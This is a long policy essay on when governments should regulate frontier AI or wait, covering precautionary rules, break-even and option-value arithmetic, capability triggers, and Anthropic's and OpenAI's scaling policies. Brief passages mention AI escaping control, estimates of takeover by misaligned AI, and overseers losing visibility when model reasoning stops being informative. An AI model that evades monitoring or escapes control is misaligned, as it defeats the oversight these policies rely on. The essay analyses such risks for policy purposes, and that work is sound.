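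This reply works only if ruin is a realistic outcome. Greater uncertainty about the number of alien invasions next year, for example, is no reason to prepare for one. The dispute therefore depends largely on Gardiner's fourth condition. Settling whether that condition is met would take arguments and experiments, rather than survey percentages, about how an AI system could escape control and what could stop it.

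A reader of the essay commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to make things worse. The objection seems right. They show that 3% is a poor basis for policy, but not that the true risk is low. Their case for waiting therefore rests on a presumption in favour of freedom, which is persuasive when a rule burdens developers but less so when a release exposes other people to a risk they never accepted.

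They still recommend some action, in the form of policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. Chisholm and Clarke, who defend minimax regret as a precautionary rule, also favour measures with a second benefit, so the two camps can agree on quite a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes reducing uncertainty a leading policy goal and calls for resilience, meaning defences spread across society. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) warns that governments that fail to invest heavily in resilience will be forced into more onerous and less effective measures.

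### One release under each rule

Suppose the ministry's specialists thought a model was 43% likely to help a novice make a pathogen, and the ministry now learns that the developer wants to publish the weights. The ministry can allow the release while it gathers evidence, or delay the release for a year and run a larger trial.

| Rule | May the ministry allow the release for now? | On what terms |
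|---|---|---|
| Rio Principle 15 | Yes | It has a reason other than missing certainty, such as the cost of a delay |
| European Commission | Yes | It assesses the consequences of inaction and publishes its reasons |
| Article 5.7, applied to inaction | Yes, on paper | It runs the trial anyway and reviews the decision within a reasonable period |
| Wingspread | Only if the developer meets the burden of proof | The developer's 57% passes "more likely than not" and fails a 95% standard |
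| Gardiner | Probably | The conditions for maximin do not all hold |
| Taleb and colleagues | No, if the pathogen could cause ruin | The developer shows near-certain safety |
| Steel | Not without some precaution | The ministry uses the cheapest precaution that passes the consistency test |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes | It invests in defences that are useful in any case |

Gardiner's rule is more permissive than it first appears. The ministry has no secure estimate of the chance that someone would use the model to start a pandemic, and that outcome is unacceptable and realistic. But if a foreign developer may publish a similar model within months, following maximin and holding this one back would not guarantee a safe minimum, so the second condition fails.

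Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is also weaker here than in the debate about extinction. The 43% still involves judgement, but it starts from an experiment on a specific ability, and the ministry can explain to the developer how it got the figure.

The Article 5.7 approach is harder to apply to open-weight models because the ministry can reverse a hold but not a release. It can lift a one-year hold whenever the trial gives a reassuring result, but if it allows the release and the trial goes badly, the review will come too late to recall the weights. The ministry therefore has to seek the missing information before publication. With a closed model, it could allow the release and run the trial at the same time, provided it had the power to make the company withdraw the model.

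## Cost-benefit rules and the value of waiting

A ministry that holds back a model for a year to run a trial gives up a year of the model's benefits in exchange for better evidence. Most precautionary rules provide no way to judge whether that trade is worthwhile. Cost-benefit analysis is meant to provide one, by comparing the cost of a measure with the harm it would prevent on average. The simplest version assumes that a government must act now or never, while a fuller version also counts what officials might learn by waiting.

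### The break-even probability

Suppose a measure costs *C* a year whether or not the danger is real. If the danger strikes, it causes a loss of *L*, and the measure averts a share *e* of that loss. Let *p* be the probability that the danger strikes in a given year. Without the measure, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected total is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. The second figure is smaller when

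*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, *p*\*. If the measure costs $2 billion a year and would avert half of a $1 trillion loss, *p*\* is $2 billion divided by $500 billion, or 0.4% a year. Someone should therefore support the measure if they put the yearly chance of the loss at 1 in 100, and oppose it if they put the chance at 1 in 1,000.

This is the earlier standard of proof, *F*/(*F* + *M*), in another form. The cost of a false alarm is *C*, and the cost of a missed danger is *eL* − *C*. This form explicitly includes the measure's effectiveness, which people can easily forget to consider when arguing about how likely or terrible a danger is. The table keeps the loss at $1 trillion and changes the other two numbers.

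| Measure | Cost per year | Share of the loss averted | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | $1 million | 1% | 0.01% |
| Safeguards that work fairly well | $2 billion | 50% | 0.4% |
| The same safeguards, if most foreign developers ignore them | $2 billion | 5% | 4% |
| A very expensive set of rules | $100 billion | 50% | 20% |

The third row reflects NTIA's worry about restricting American open-weight models while other countries keep publishing theirs. The danger is the same as in the second row, but the evidence has to be ten times as strong. The last row has a rough real-world counterpart. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, a submission to the White House science office, cites an estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost firms more than $1 trillion over a decade. That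 estimate covers many conflicting laws, so it is a poor guide to the cost of any single AI rule.

### What waiting adds

The break-even rule leaves out the possibility of deciding later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in separate work the same year, showed why that matters. Arrow and Fisher considered a government deciding whether to let someone develop a wilderness. The government can allow development later, but it cannot restore the wilderness once it is developed. If it expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, waiting has an extra value that an ordinary cost-benefit comparison leaves out.

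Economists call this quasi-option value, or often just option value. The OECD describes it as the value of information gained by delaying a decision to take an irreversible action. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and there is an opportunity to learn.

Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of being real and would do 100 units of harm if it is. A measure costing 10 units would avert all of the harm. The ministry can act now, never act, or wait one period, after which it learns the truth and acts only if the danger is real. The loss from waiting depends on how much of the harm occurs before anyone sees the danger.

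| Decision | Cost if the danger is real (20%) | Cost if it is not (80%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Never act | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Wait, and a tenth of the harm comes first | 10 + 10 = 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Wait, and half of the harm comes first | 50 + 10 = 60 | 0 | 12 |

The break-even probability here is 10%, so a ministry that had to choose between acting now and never acting should act on a 20% probability of harm. But if only a tenth of the harm comes early, waiting has a much lower expected loss than acting now. The best economic argument for a not-yet decision is that waiting can be right even when the evidence is strong enough to justify a measure. If half of the harm comes early, the ministry should act now.

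A ministry that could learn the truth at once would pay 10 only if the danger were real, or 2 on average, so the information is worth 8 compared with acting without it. Waiting for the information adds 2 in expected harm if a tenth of the harm comes early, so the value of waiting is 6. If half comes early, waiting adds 10 and its value falls to −2. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, proved that option value can never exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole, at least when the choice is between full development and none. Officials who expect to learn nothing that would change their minds therefore can't cite option value as a reason to wait.

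The ministry in the table always finds out in time. Suppose instead that it detects a real danger only with probability *q*. Detecting it costs 20, as before, while missing it costs the full 100. When a tenth of the harm comes early, waiting costs

0.2 × [20*q* + 100(1 − *q*)] = 20 − 16*q*

This is less than 10 only if *q* exceeds 0.625. That threshold rises to about 0.71 if 20% of the harm comes early and about 0.83 if 30% does. If 40% comes early, waiting is only as good as acting even with perfect detection.

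The good test described earlier caught 70% of dangerous models, so waiting for its result costs 8.8, slightly less than acting. The poor test caught 30%, so waiting for its result costs 15.2. Both tests also flagged 5% of harmless models, which adds another 0.4 to each cost of waiting and raises the required *q* to 0.65.

A model that passes the poor test still has about a 16% chance of being dangerous. With 90 units of harm still to come, the expected loss is about 14, so the ministry should spend the 10 even if the model passes. Since the result wouldn't change the decision, the ministry would gain nothing by waiting for it. The ministry also has to fund detection, because if it waits without looking, *q* is close to zero and its expected loss is nearly 20.

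### Both choices can be hard to undo

The International Center for Law & Economics uses Arrow and Fisher's reason for stopping a developer to argue that regulators should hold back. It wants agencies to preserve the option value of waiting by gathering evidence before they impose "irreversible regulatory costs". In the meantime, agencies would apply existing laws on matters such as fraud and product safety to AI.

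Regulation can be hard to reverse, and some of its effects can be irreversible. A bad rule stays in force until someone repeals it, whereas a bad product loses its customers. Companies cannot recover what they spend on compliance, and the OECD makes the same general point about equipment with only one use. Even the prospect of a rule can do lasting damage. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo showing that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it appeared that product liability might be extended. Changing the law later would not automatically produce the inventions that nobody worked on in those years.

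Releasing a technology can be just as hard to reverse. Open weights are the clearest case, but Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give an example that also applies to closed models. Once secondary schools rely on language models, they may be unable to stop using them even if it becomes clear that pupils are learning less. Gans adds that research can become locked into one approach. Nuclear engineers developed reactor designs that suited military needs, and safer or more efficient alternatives fell behind. An AI regulator might likewise discover a harm only after safer designs had been neglected for years.

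So both acting and waiting have option value, and a government has to ask whether regulating too early or waiting too long would be harder to correct. The International Center for Law & Economics considers mainly the harm from premature rules. But it also recommends that AI rules expire on a set date and undergo regular review, which weakens its premise because such rules are easier to correct.

In the example, suppose the ministry could recover half of the 10 by lifting the measure if the danger proved unreal. Acting now would then cost 10 in one case out of five and 5 in the other four, or 6 on average. Waiting would be cheaper only if less than a fifth of the harm came early, down from two-fifths before. An expiry date can therefore justify acting now on evidence that would otherwise favor waiting.

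The International Center for Law & Economics cites human spaceflight as a precedent for restraint. A 2004 law barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of commercial passengers for years, unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to disclose the risks in writing and obtain passengers' consent. The industry grew, and the agency gained flight data on which to base later rules. But the agency kept its power to license launches and protect the general public throughout. Congress delayed protection only for people who had agreed to the risk, and many of the people an AI-assisted cyberattack would harm have not agreed to it.

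The calculation about lifting a measure also assumed that the ministry would learn the truth while the measure was in force. That is plausible if the evidence comes from laboratory trials, but less plausible if it comes from watching people use the product.

### Learning from time or learning from use

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that Arrow and Fisher had assumed "independent learning", meaning that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Economists who model AI regulation disagree about whether that assumption fits AI, which explains much of their disagreement about policy.

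Acemoglu and Lensman keep the assumption. In their model, every sector of the economy can use an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if so, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year makes it less likely. A sector should adopt the new technology when

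yearly gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if stuck

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. In the numerical example these start at 20%, 5% and 50%, which multiply to 0.5%, so a sector should wait until its yearly gain is more than 0.5% of what it would lose by being stuck. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 8%, and the required gain falls to about 0.2% of the loss.

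The result is slow adoption that speeds up later, beginning with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%. Where the damage would exceed the technology's output, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because its potential for harm grows with its capabilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. Where the damage would be small, faster growth is a reason for faster adoption.

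In the model, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. They warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, one of which is that society learns about a technology equally quickly however widely it is used. They defend this assumption on the grounds that many misuses become apparent without wide adoption.

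Gans changes that assumption by making the chance of discovering a harm equal to the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and does damage of 4 in each if it is harmful. Ignoring discounting, a government that expects to learn nothing should release it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. At 30%, a release loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But full use reveals whether the technology is harmful, so the government can withdraw it if it is, and gain 1 in the second period in the 70% of cases where it is not. The expected total is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the government should release the technology even though it expects net harm at first. With this learning, release is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is below 40%.

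This works because the government can withdraw the technology after one period. If it can't, a 30% chance of harm rules out any release. At 27%, the best choice is to release to about 45% of the economy, which gives a fair chance of seeing the harm while limiting how much of it is permanent. A developer of open weights can't limit a release to part of the economy, so Gans's argument for learning by release applies mainly to closed models.

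Gans also points out that laboratory tests tend to miss harms that depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once millions of people use it. Officials might learn very little about such harms from a long delay.

### Tests, speed limits and risk ceilings

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) also assumes that learning comes from use, but in its model a developer can start with a limited group of users. The developer is more optimistic than the public about the harm to other people. Without regulation, it releases the product too widely at first and sometimes keeps selling it when the regulator would withdraw it.

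A tax equal to the damage would solve this if everyone agreed about the risk. But an optimistic developer expects to owe little and goes ahead. The regulator could adjust the tax for the developer's optimism, but it can't observe what the developer believes, and the developer would pay less by pretending to be worried. Guerreiro and colleagues find that two-stage approval works better. The regulator first either allows the release or requires a test on a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to permit a wider release or order a withdrawal.

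Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as a sign that companies will sometimes test in this way voluntarily, though that release was also meant to help defenders. Their result holds only if withdrawal is possible, and it measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is the one who is wrong about the risk, it will enforce its mistake through its power to withhold approval.

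*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. Society learns about a technology by scaling it up, which cannot be undone, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The regulator in the model doesn't know what the company has learned or how much it cares about harm to others. The best policy in the worst case is a speed limit, a cap on how far the company can scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and raises it as evidence comes in.

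The company is keener than the public to push ahead, so if it chooses to go slower than the speed limit, it has probably learned something that would worry the public too. The regulator can therefore leave that decision alone and only needs to stop the company from going too fast. The speed limit is also the only policy of this kind that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway through.

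In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo explain why they prefer hard caps to taxes. If the harms are rare and extreme, each period without a disaster makes a developer a little more confident, perhaps enough to continue when the regulator would have stopped. A cap prevents the developer from continuing, while a tax may not. Their argument is a useful corrective to Acemoglu and Lensman's model, in which years without a disaster are always good news.

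Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the cap for AI should be. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training the largest models looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling up taught people a great deal. That is some evidence for a higher cap in 2023, but it doesn't show that a pause was a bad decision given what people knew then, because continuing could have been an unwise gamble even though it turned out well.

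All of these models treat waiting mainly as a way to find out how dangerous a technology is, while *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats it as a way to make the technology less dangerous. In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The regulator wants to promise a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline that keeps development from falling too far behind a foreign rival. But the regulator does not know how much protection a month of safety research provides.

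Gan bases the scenario on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and states that its figures are not estimates. At full speed, the leading laboratory takes 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The deadline allows 12 more months. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as risky as the ceiling permits, so the research must halve the risk nearly six times. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months.

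That fits within the 30 months available. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises. At 69% or more, one plan can keep both. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late, using its growing supply of chips to continue the safety work. At 69%, this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service and receive nothing for the first 30 months. Between 57% and 69%, Gan does not know whether any policy would keep both promises.

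The 75% figure is higher than most others. Gan mentions one forecasting group's 25% estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. A lower figure does not change the 57% and 69% limits, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

Slowing down can also raise the risk of catastrophe. If safety research achieves nothing, a slower laboratory spends more time operating dangerous models, and in the scenario, limiting the computing power for capability research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A government that delays a technology to gain time therefore needs some reason to think that people will use the time well.

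| Model | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Society learns as time passes; some sectors cannot switch back | Adopt slowly at first, and more slowly if the technology is powerful and the possible damage large |
| Gans | Society learns from use | Release sooner if withdrawal is possible; otherwise the answer depends on how likely harm seems |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Society learns from a limited release; developers are too optimistic; withdrawal is possible | Require a test where the risk is uncertain, then approve or withdraw |
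| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Society learns from both time and use; scaling up is irreversible | Cap the speed and adjust the cap as evidence arrives |
| Gan | Safety research reduces the risk by an unknown amount | Promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline only if research is productive enough |

The best assumption depends on the risk. A laboratory trial can show whether a model helps novices with biology before anyone releases it, so a delay can produce useful evidence. The same model's effect on schools depends on how pupils and teachers adapt, and a limited release that the company can reverse would probably show more than another year of testing. One model can pose both kinds of risk, so a single decision to release or withhold it may be too coarse. A developer could, for example, offer it to schools in one region while restricting its biological abilities with a filter.

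### Objections to the arithmetic

The most common complaint is that officials invent the probabilities. This is partly justified. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% probability by doubling a survey median of about 10%, and they acknowledge huge uncertainty about the values in their model. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite forecasts of AI's extreme risks in which the upper and lower quartiles differ by a factor of about 100.

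The break-even rule can still work despite that much disagreement, because it depends only on whether the probability of a loss is above or below a threshold. Suppose forecasters put the probability of a $1 trillion loss at anywhere from 0.02% to 2% a year. The reporting duty in the first table breaks even at 0.01%, so it is worth having whichever forecaster is right. The $100 billion set of rules breaks even at 20%, so it is not worth having on any of the forecasts. The $2 billion safeguards break even at 0.4%, so whether they are worth having depends on which forecaster is right. The objection is sound for measures like these, whose thresholds fall within the range of forecasts. For them, officials would do better to publish the threshold and argue about whether the probability exceeds it than to defend a precise forecast.

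A government that refuses to name a probability still makes a decision that implies one. If it permanently rejects the $2 billion safeguards, it is acting as though the chance is below 0.4%, unless it doubts the other figures. Waiting relies on even more guesses, including how much harm will come early and how likely the government is to detect the danger. Reliance on guesses is therefore at least as good a reason to distrust the case for waiting as the case for acting.

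Extreme losses cause a different difficulty, because almost any measure passes if the loss is large enough. If the loss in the example rises from $1 trillion to $1,000 trillion, the break-even probability of the $2 billion safeguards falls to 1 in 250,000, and nobody can estimate a chance that small. One response is to require a realistic account of how the loss would happen and how the measure would prevent it, which limits both *p* and *e*. Another is to avoid adding catastrophe and ordinary costs together. Gan reports the remaining risk and the lost services separately and lets the reader decide how to trade one against the other.

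The models also mostly assume that society is neutral about risk, so that a 1% chance of losing 100 is as bad as losing 1 for certain. Few people are neutral about the risk of losing everything. Acemoglu and Lensman note research by Charles Jones in which the decision to use a life-threatening AI depends crucially on how much people dislike risk. Including this dislike in the models would generally favour more caution about a catastrophe, but they would still need an estimate of its probability.

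Option value also does least to justify waiting when the possible losses are worst. If the harm comes all at once, the first clear sign of danger is the disaster itself, and waiting leads to the same loss as never acting. Waiting makes sense for such a risk only if something less harmful would give a warning first. NTIA hoped closed models would give that warning for open ones.

Critics of regulation add that the calculation leaves out AI's benefits. Gans argues that the evidence for these benefits, such as higher productivity among less experienced workers, is currently stronger than the evidence for many of AI's harms. A regulator that counts only the cost of compliance misses the value of products that are never released, so *C* should include that value too. If the $2 billion safeguards also prevented useful innovation worth $8 billion a year, the break-even probability would rise from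 0.4% to 2%.

The same correction applies to a measure's benefits. If safeguards against a catastrophe also prevented $1.5 billion a year of everyday fraud, their net cost would fall to $500 million and the break-even probability to 0.1%. Benefits that a measure postpones should also count for less than benefits it destroys. A one-year hold on a medical model delays its cures by a year, which can be a serious loss to patients who are ill now, but most of the model's lifetime value remains.

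## Triggers fixed in advance, and whether they have held

Waiting works only if officials notice a danger in time and then act on it. A trigger should help them do both. It is an indicator value, fixed in advance, at which a stated response is due. Officials can still demand more evidence after a model reaches that value, but they have to do so in public and go back on their earlier commitment.

### The parts of a trigger

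Suppose the ministry from the earlier examples decides not to require safeguards yet and publishes a rule. Every six months, the national testing institute will run a laboratory trial of the leading models. If access to a model raises the share of novices who complete a harmless stand-in task by 5 percentage points, the minister must require filters on biological questions within 60 days.

The indicator here is the difference in performance between novices with and without the model, and the trigger value is 5 points. The rule also sets a testing schedule, a response and a person who must act. Without that person, the institute could publish an alarming figure and nobody would have to respond. The stand-in task provides a safety margin if it is easier than making a real weapon, because novices should then manage the task some time before they could make the weapon.

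The rule still has a gap, because a trigger needs a standard of proof as well as a number. The 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no gain from AI on its main measure but could not rule out a gain of about 7 points. After that result, a ministry that acts only when a trial shows a 5-point gain would have kept waiting, while one that acts unless a trial rules out a 5-point gain would have had to require the filters.

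### If-then commitments

The best-known way to fix triggers in advance for AI is the if-then commitment. If a model has a certain capability, the developer delays releasing or even building it until certain protections are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

In the primer's main example, the "tripwire" is a model's ability to talk a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. According to the notes, this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a "substantial chance" of success means something like more than 10%. A developer whose model crosses that line may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting this help. The developer must also store the weights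 where terrorists are very unlikely to get them, and if it can't manage this, it shouldn't keep the model.

People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can accept the same commitment, because those who expect it soon get protections soon and those who think it is far off expect to pay for little more than testing. A government that would otherwise say "not yet" can instead agree now to intervene if specified conditions are met.

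Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests criteria for choosing tripwires. The capability should be one that might emerge fairly soon and could plausibly lead to very large harm, for instance a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage. The protections should also be difficult to put in place, because if they are cheap and quick, a developer should adopt them as soon as the risk seems somewhat plausible.

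Karnofsky also wants each tripwire to be precise enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. A model that passes might still be harmless in practice, but there would be no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky would then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act accordingly. NTIA's example grid had no such default for an inconclusive result.

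If-then commitments suit some risks better than others. The primer concedes that harms which build up through many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and that governments may do better to notice them and respond.

### What the trigger should measure

| Trigger | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model can guide a novice through a hard laboratory task | Close to the danger itself | Tests are slow and often inconclusive |
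| Computing power | Training took more than 10^25 operations | Easy to count, and known before release | Only loosely related to danger |
| Incident | Someone uses a model in a serious attack | Hard to dispute | Comes after the harm, if anyone notices |
| Estimated risk | The yearly chance of a catastrophe exceeds a ceiling | Takes account of safeguards as well as abilities | Depends on contested estimates |

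Legislators have mostly used the computing power spent on training as the trigger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. Its duties then include testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations including later fine-tuning, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

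A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, so a trigger based on computing power can fire early. But a fixed number goes out of date. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train now would take about 7 × 10^25 next year, below California's threshold, and about 7 × 10^24 in three years, below Europe's, so neither law would cover it even though it would be just as capable.

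Incident triggers fire late, and it is hard to define what counts as an incident. McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company had blocked multiple accounts whose activity could have supported weapons development. A trigger limited to completed attacks would exclude these cases, but one that covered every suspicious account might fire constantly.

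Gan's monthly ceiling on the risk of catastrophe is an estimated-risk trigger. Its advantage is that a very capable model could pass if it had very good safeguards, but a regulator could estimate the risk as above the ceiling while the developer estimates it as below. An agency can combine the approaches, using computing power to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which need safeguards.

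### How early a trigger must fire

Suppose a government needs 12 months to put a response in place, and open-weight models match closed ones after 3 months. If the trigger fires on the day a closed model gains a dangerous capability, an open model will have it in month 3 and the response will arrive in month 12, which is 9 months too late. The trigger must therefore fire 9 months before closed models reach the capability. In general,

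margin = response time − lag between closed and open models

The testing schedule adds to the margin officials need. If the institute tests every 3 months and takes another month to report, officials may learn up to 4 months late that a model has crossed the line. That delay would bring the margin to 13 months.

Officials also have to convert the margin into a value they can test for. Suppose the indicator is the longest hacking task a model can complete, measured in hours of expert work, and officials consider 64 hours dangerous. If the figure doubles every 4 months, it will be 64 / 2^(9/4), or about 13 hours, 9 months before it reaches 64, so a 9-month margin puts the trigger at 13 hours. A 13-month margin puts it at about 7 hours, a level at which the models may look quite harmless.

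This calculation depends on the speed of progress. If the figure starts to double every 2 months, the rise from 13 hours to 64 takes 4.5 months instead of 9, and the response arrives 4.5 months late. The calculation also depends on the lag. Raschka's lag of two months for general ability would require a margin of 10 months, while Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity would require only 5 or 6.

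Officials can only forecast the speed of progress, so the margin should allow for error. Suppose the middle forecast is that the figure will double every 4 months, but a quarter of forecasters expect it to double every 3 months or faster. If it doubles every 3 months, a trigger at 13 hours fires about two months too late, and a cautious ministry would set the trigger at 64 / 2^3, or 8 hours. Even if forecasters have no bias, a margin based on their middle estimate will be too thin about half the time, and more often if they tend to underestimate the speed of progress.

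With a wider margin, a trigger that fires a year early will sometimes fire for a danger that never comes. Acting in two stages can reduce the harm from these false alarms. When the indicator reaches the early value, officials draft the restriction, hire staff and settle who has the legal power to act, and these preparations are far easier to abandon than a ban. When it reaches the later value, they apply the restriction. If the preparation cuts the remaining response time from 12 months to 2, and the lag is still 3 months, the second trigger can fire after a closed model gains the capability and still leave a month to spare.

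Anthropic's 2023 policy aimed for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, between the models the company tested and those it feared would be dangerous. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company replaced the number in October 2024 with a general duty to estimate how further progress would affect its models, because the science could not support a precise buffer. That reason is fair, but a rough figure, labelled as rough, at least allows outsiders to check whether a company has kept to it.

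### Ending a wait without proof of danger

Several changes can undermine a decision to wait even if nobody has shown that a model is dangerous. One is that tests can no longer rule the danger out. If a ministry waited because models failed certain tests, it loses that reason when models start to pass them, whatever harder tests later show. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a "zone of ambiguity" in its announcement of version 3 of its policy, because quick biology tests support neither a strong argument that the risk is low nor a strong one that it is high.

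Open models may also catch up faster than a government can respond. A ministry that needs 12 months to respond can wait for a positive test if open models trail the leading closed models by 14 months. If the lag falls to 3 months, waiting for a positive test will make the response late, even if no model has become more dangerous. The ministry then has to start before a positive test or shorten its response time.

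Officials may lose their means of monitoring if a developer withdraws from voluntary tests or if its models' written reasoning stops being informative, as OpenAI partly found with GPT-6 Astra. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that, as Claude does more of the company's work, the organisation "may lose visibility across certain processes". In the earlier calculations, waiting made sense only if officials had a good chance of detecting the danger, so losing the means to detect it is a reason to reopen the decision.

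Finally, someone may invent a cheaper measure. The $2 billion safeguards in the previous section broke even at a 0.4% yearly chance of disaster. If their cost falls to $400 million, they break even at 0.08%, and a forecast that was too low to justify them may now be high enough. Safeguards do improve. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, nearly three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological filters. The target was for the system to find at least as much as all the outsiders the company pays to look for such flaws combined.

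A government can list all of these in a decision to wait as grounds for reopening it. They are often easier to check than a capability; for example, anyone can compare a lag of 3 months with a response time of 12 months.

### Two triggers that fired in 2025

Companies have used triggers for longer than governments have, so most of the track record comes from them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons.

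In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold that requires them, though it had not determined that the model had done so. The protections included programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous biology, controls on who could bypass that screening, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights.

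In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as "High" in biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework. It switched on the safeguards for that level as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In both cases the trigger held. The companies could have called the evidence inconclusive and carried on, but they treated inconclusive evidence as a reason to act. They could, however, afford the response, and Anthropic says that it could implement ASL-3 on its own at reasonable cost. These cases are therefore good evidence that a company will honour a trigger when the response is an expensive filter, but almost no evidence of what it will do when the response is to stop.

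### What version 3 of Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Pausing was the default, but Anthropic could lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without similar protections.

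Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to share policy proposals with governments. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which developers should make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic says of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

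Anthropic's policy still requires it to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, and this delay lasts as long as Anthropic believes its lead is significant. The second is when it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can show they have contained the risk, and its own protections are worse than theirs. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

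This moves the burden of proof. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards were adequate before it could proceed. Now the duty to delay applies only if someone shows that Anthropic is well ahead or that its rivals are safe. If the evidence about competitors is unclear, as it usually will be, the company may proceed.

The policy replaces the old promises with requirements to disclose more. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and set and publish safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Outsiders must review a report if it covers highly capable models and the published version leaves out important information.

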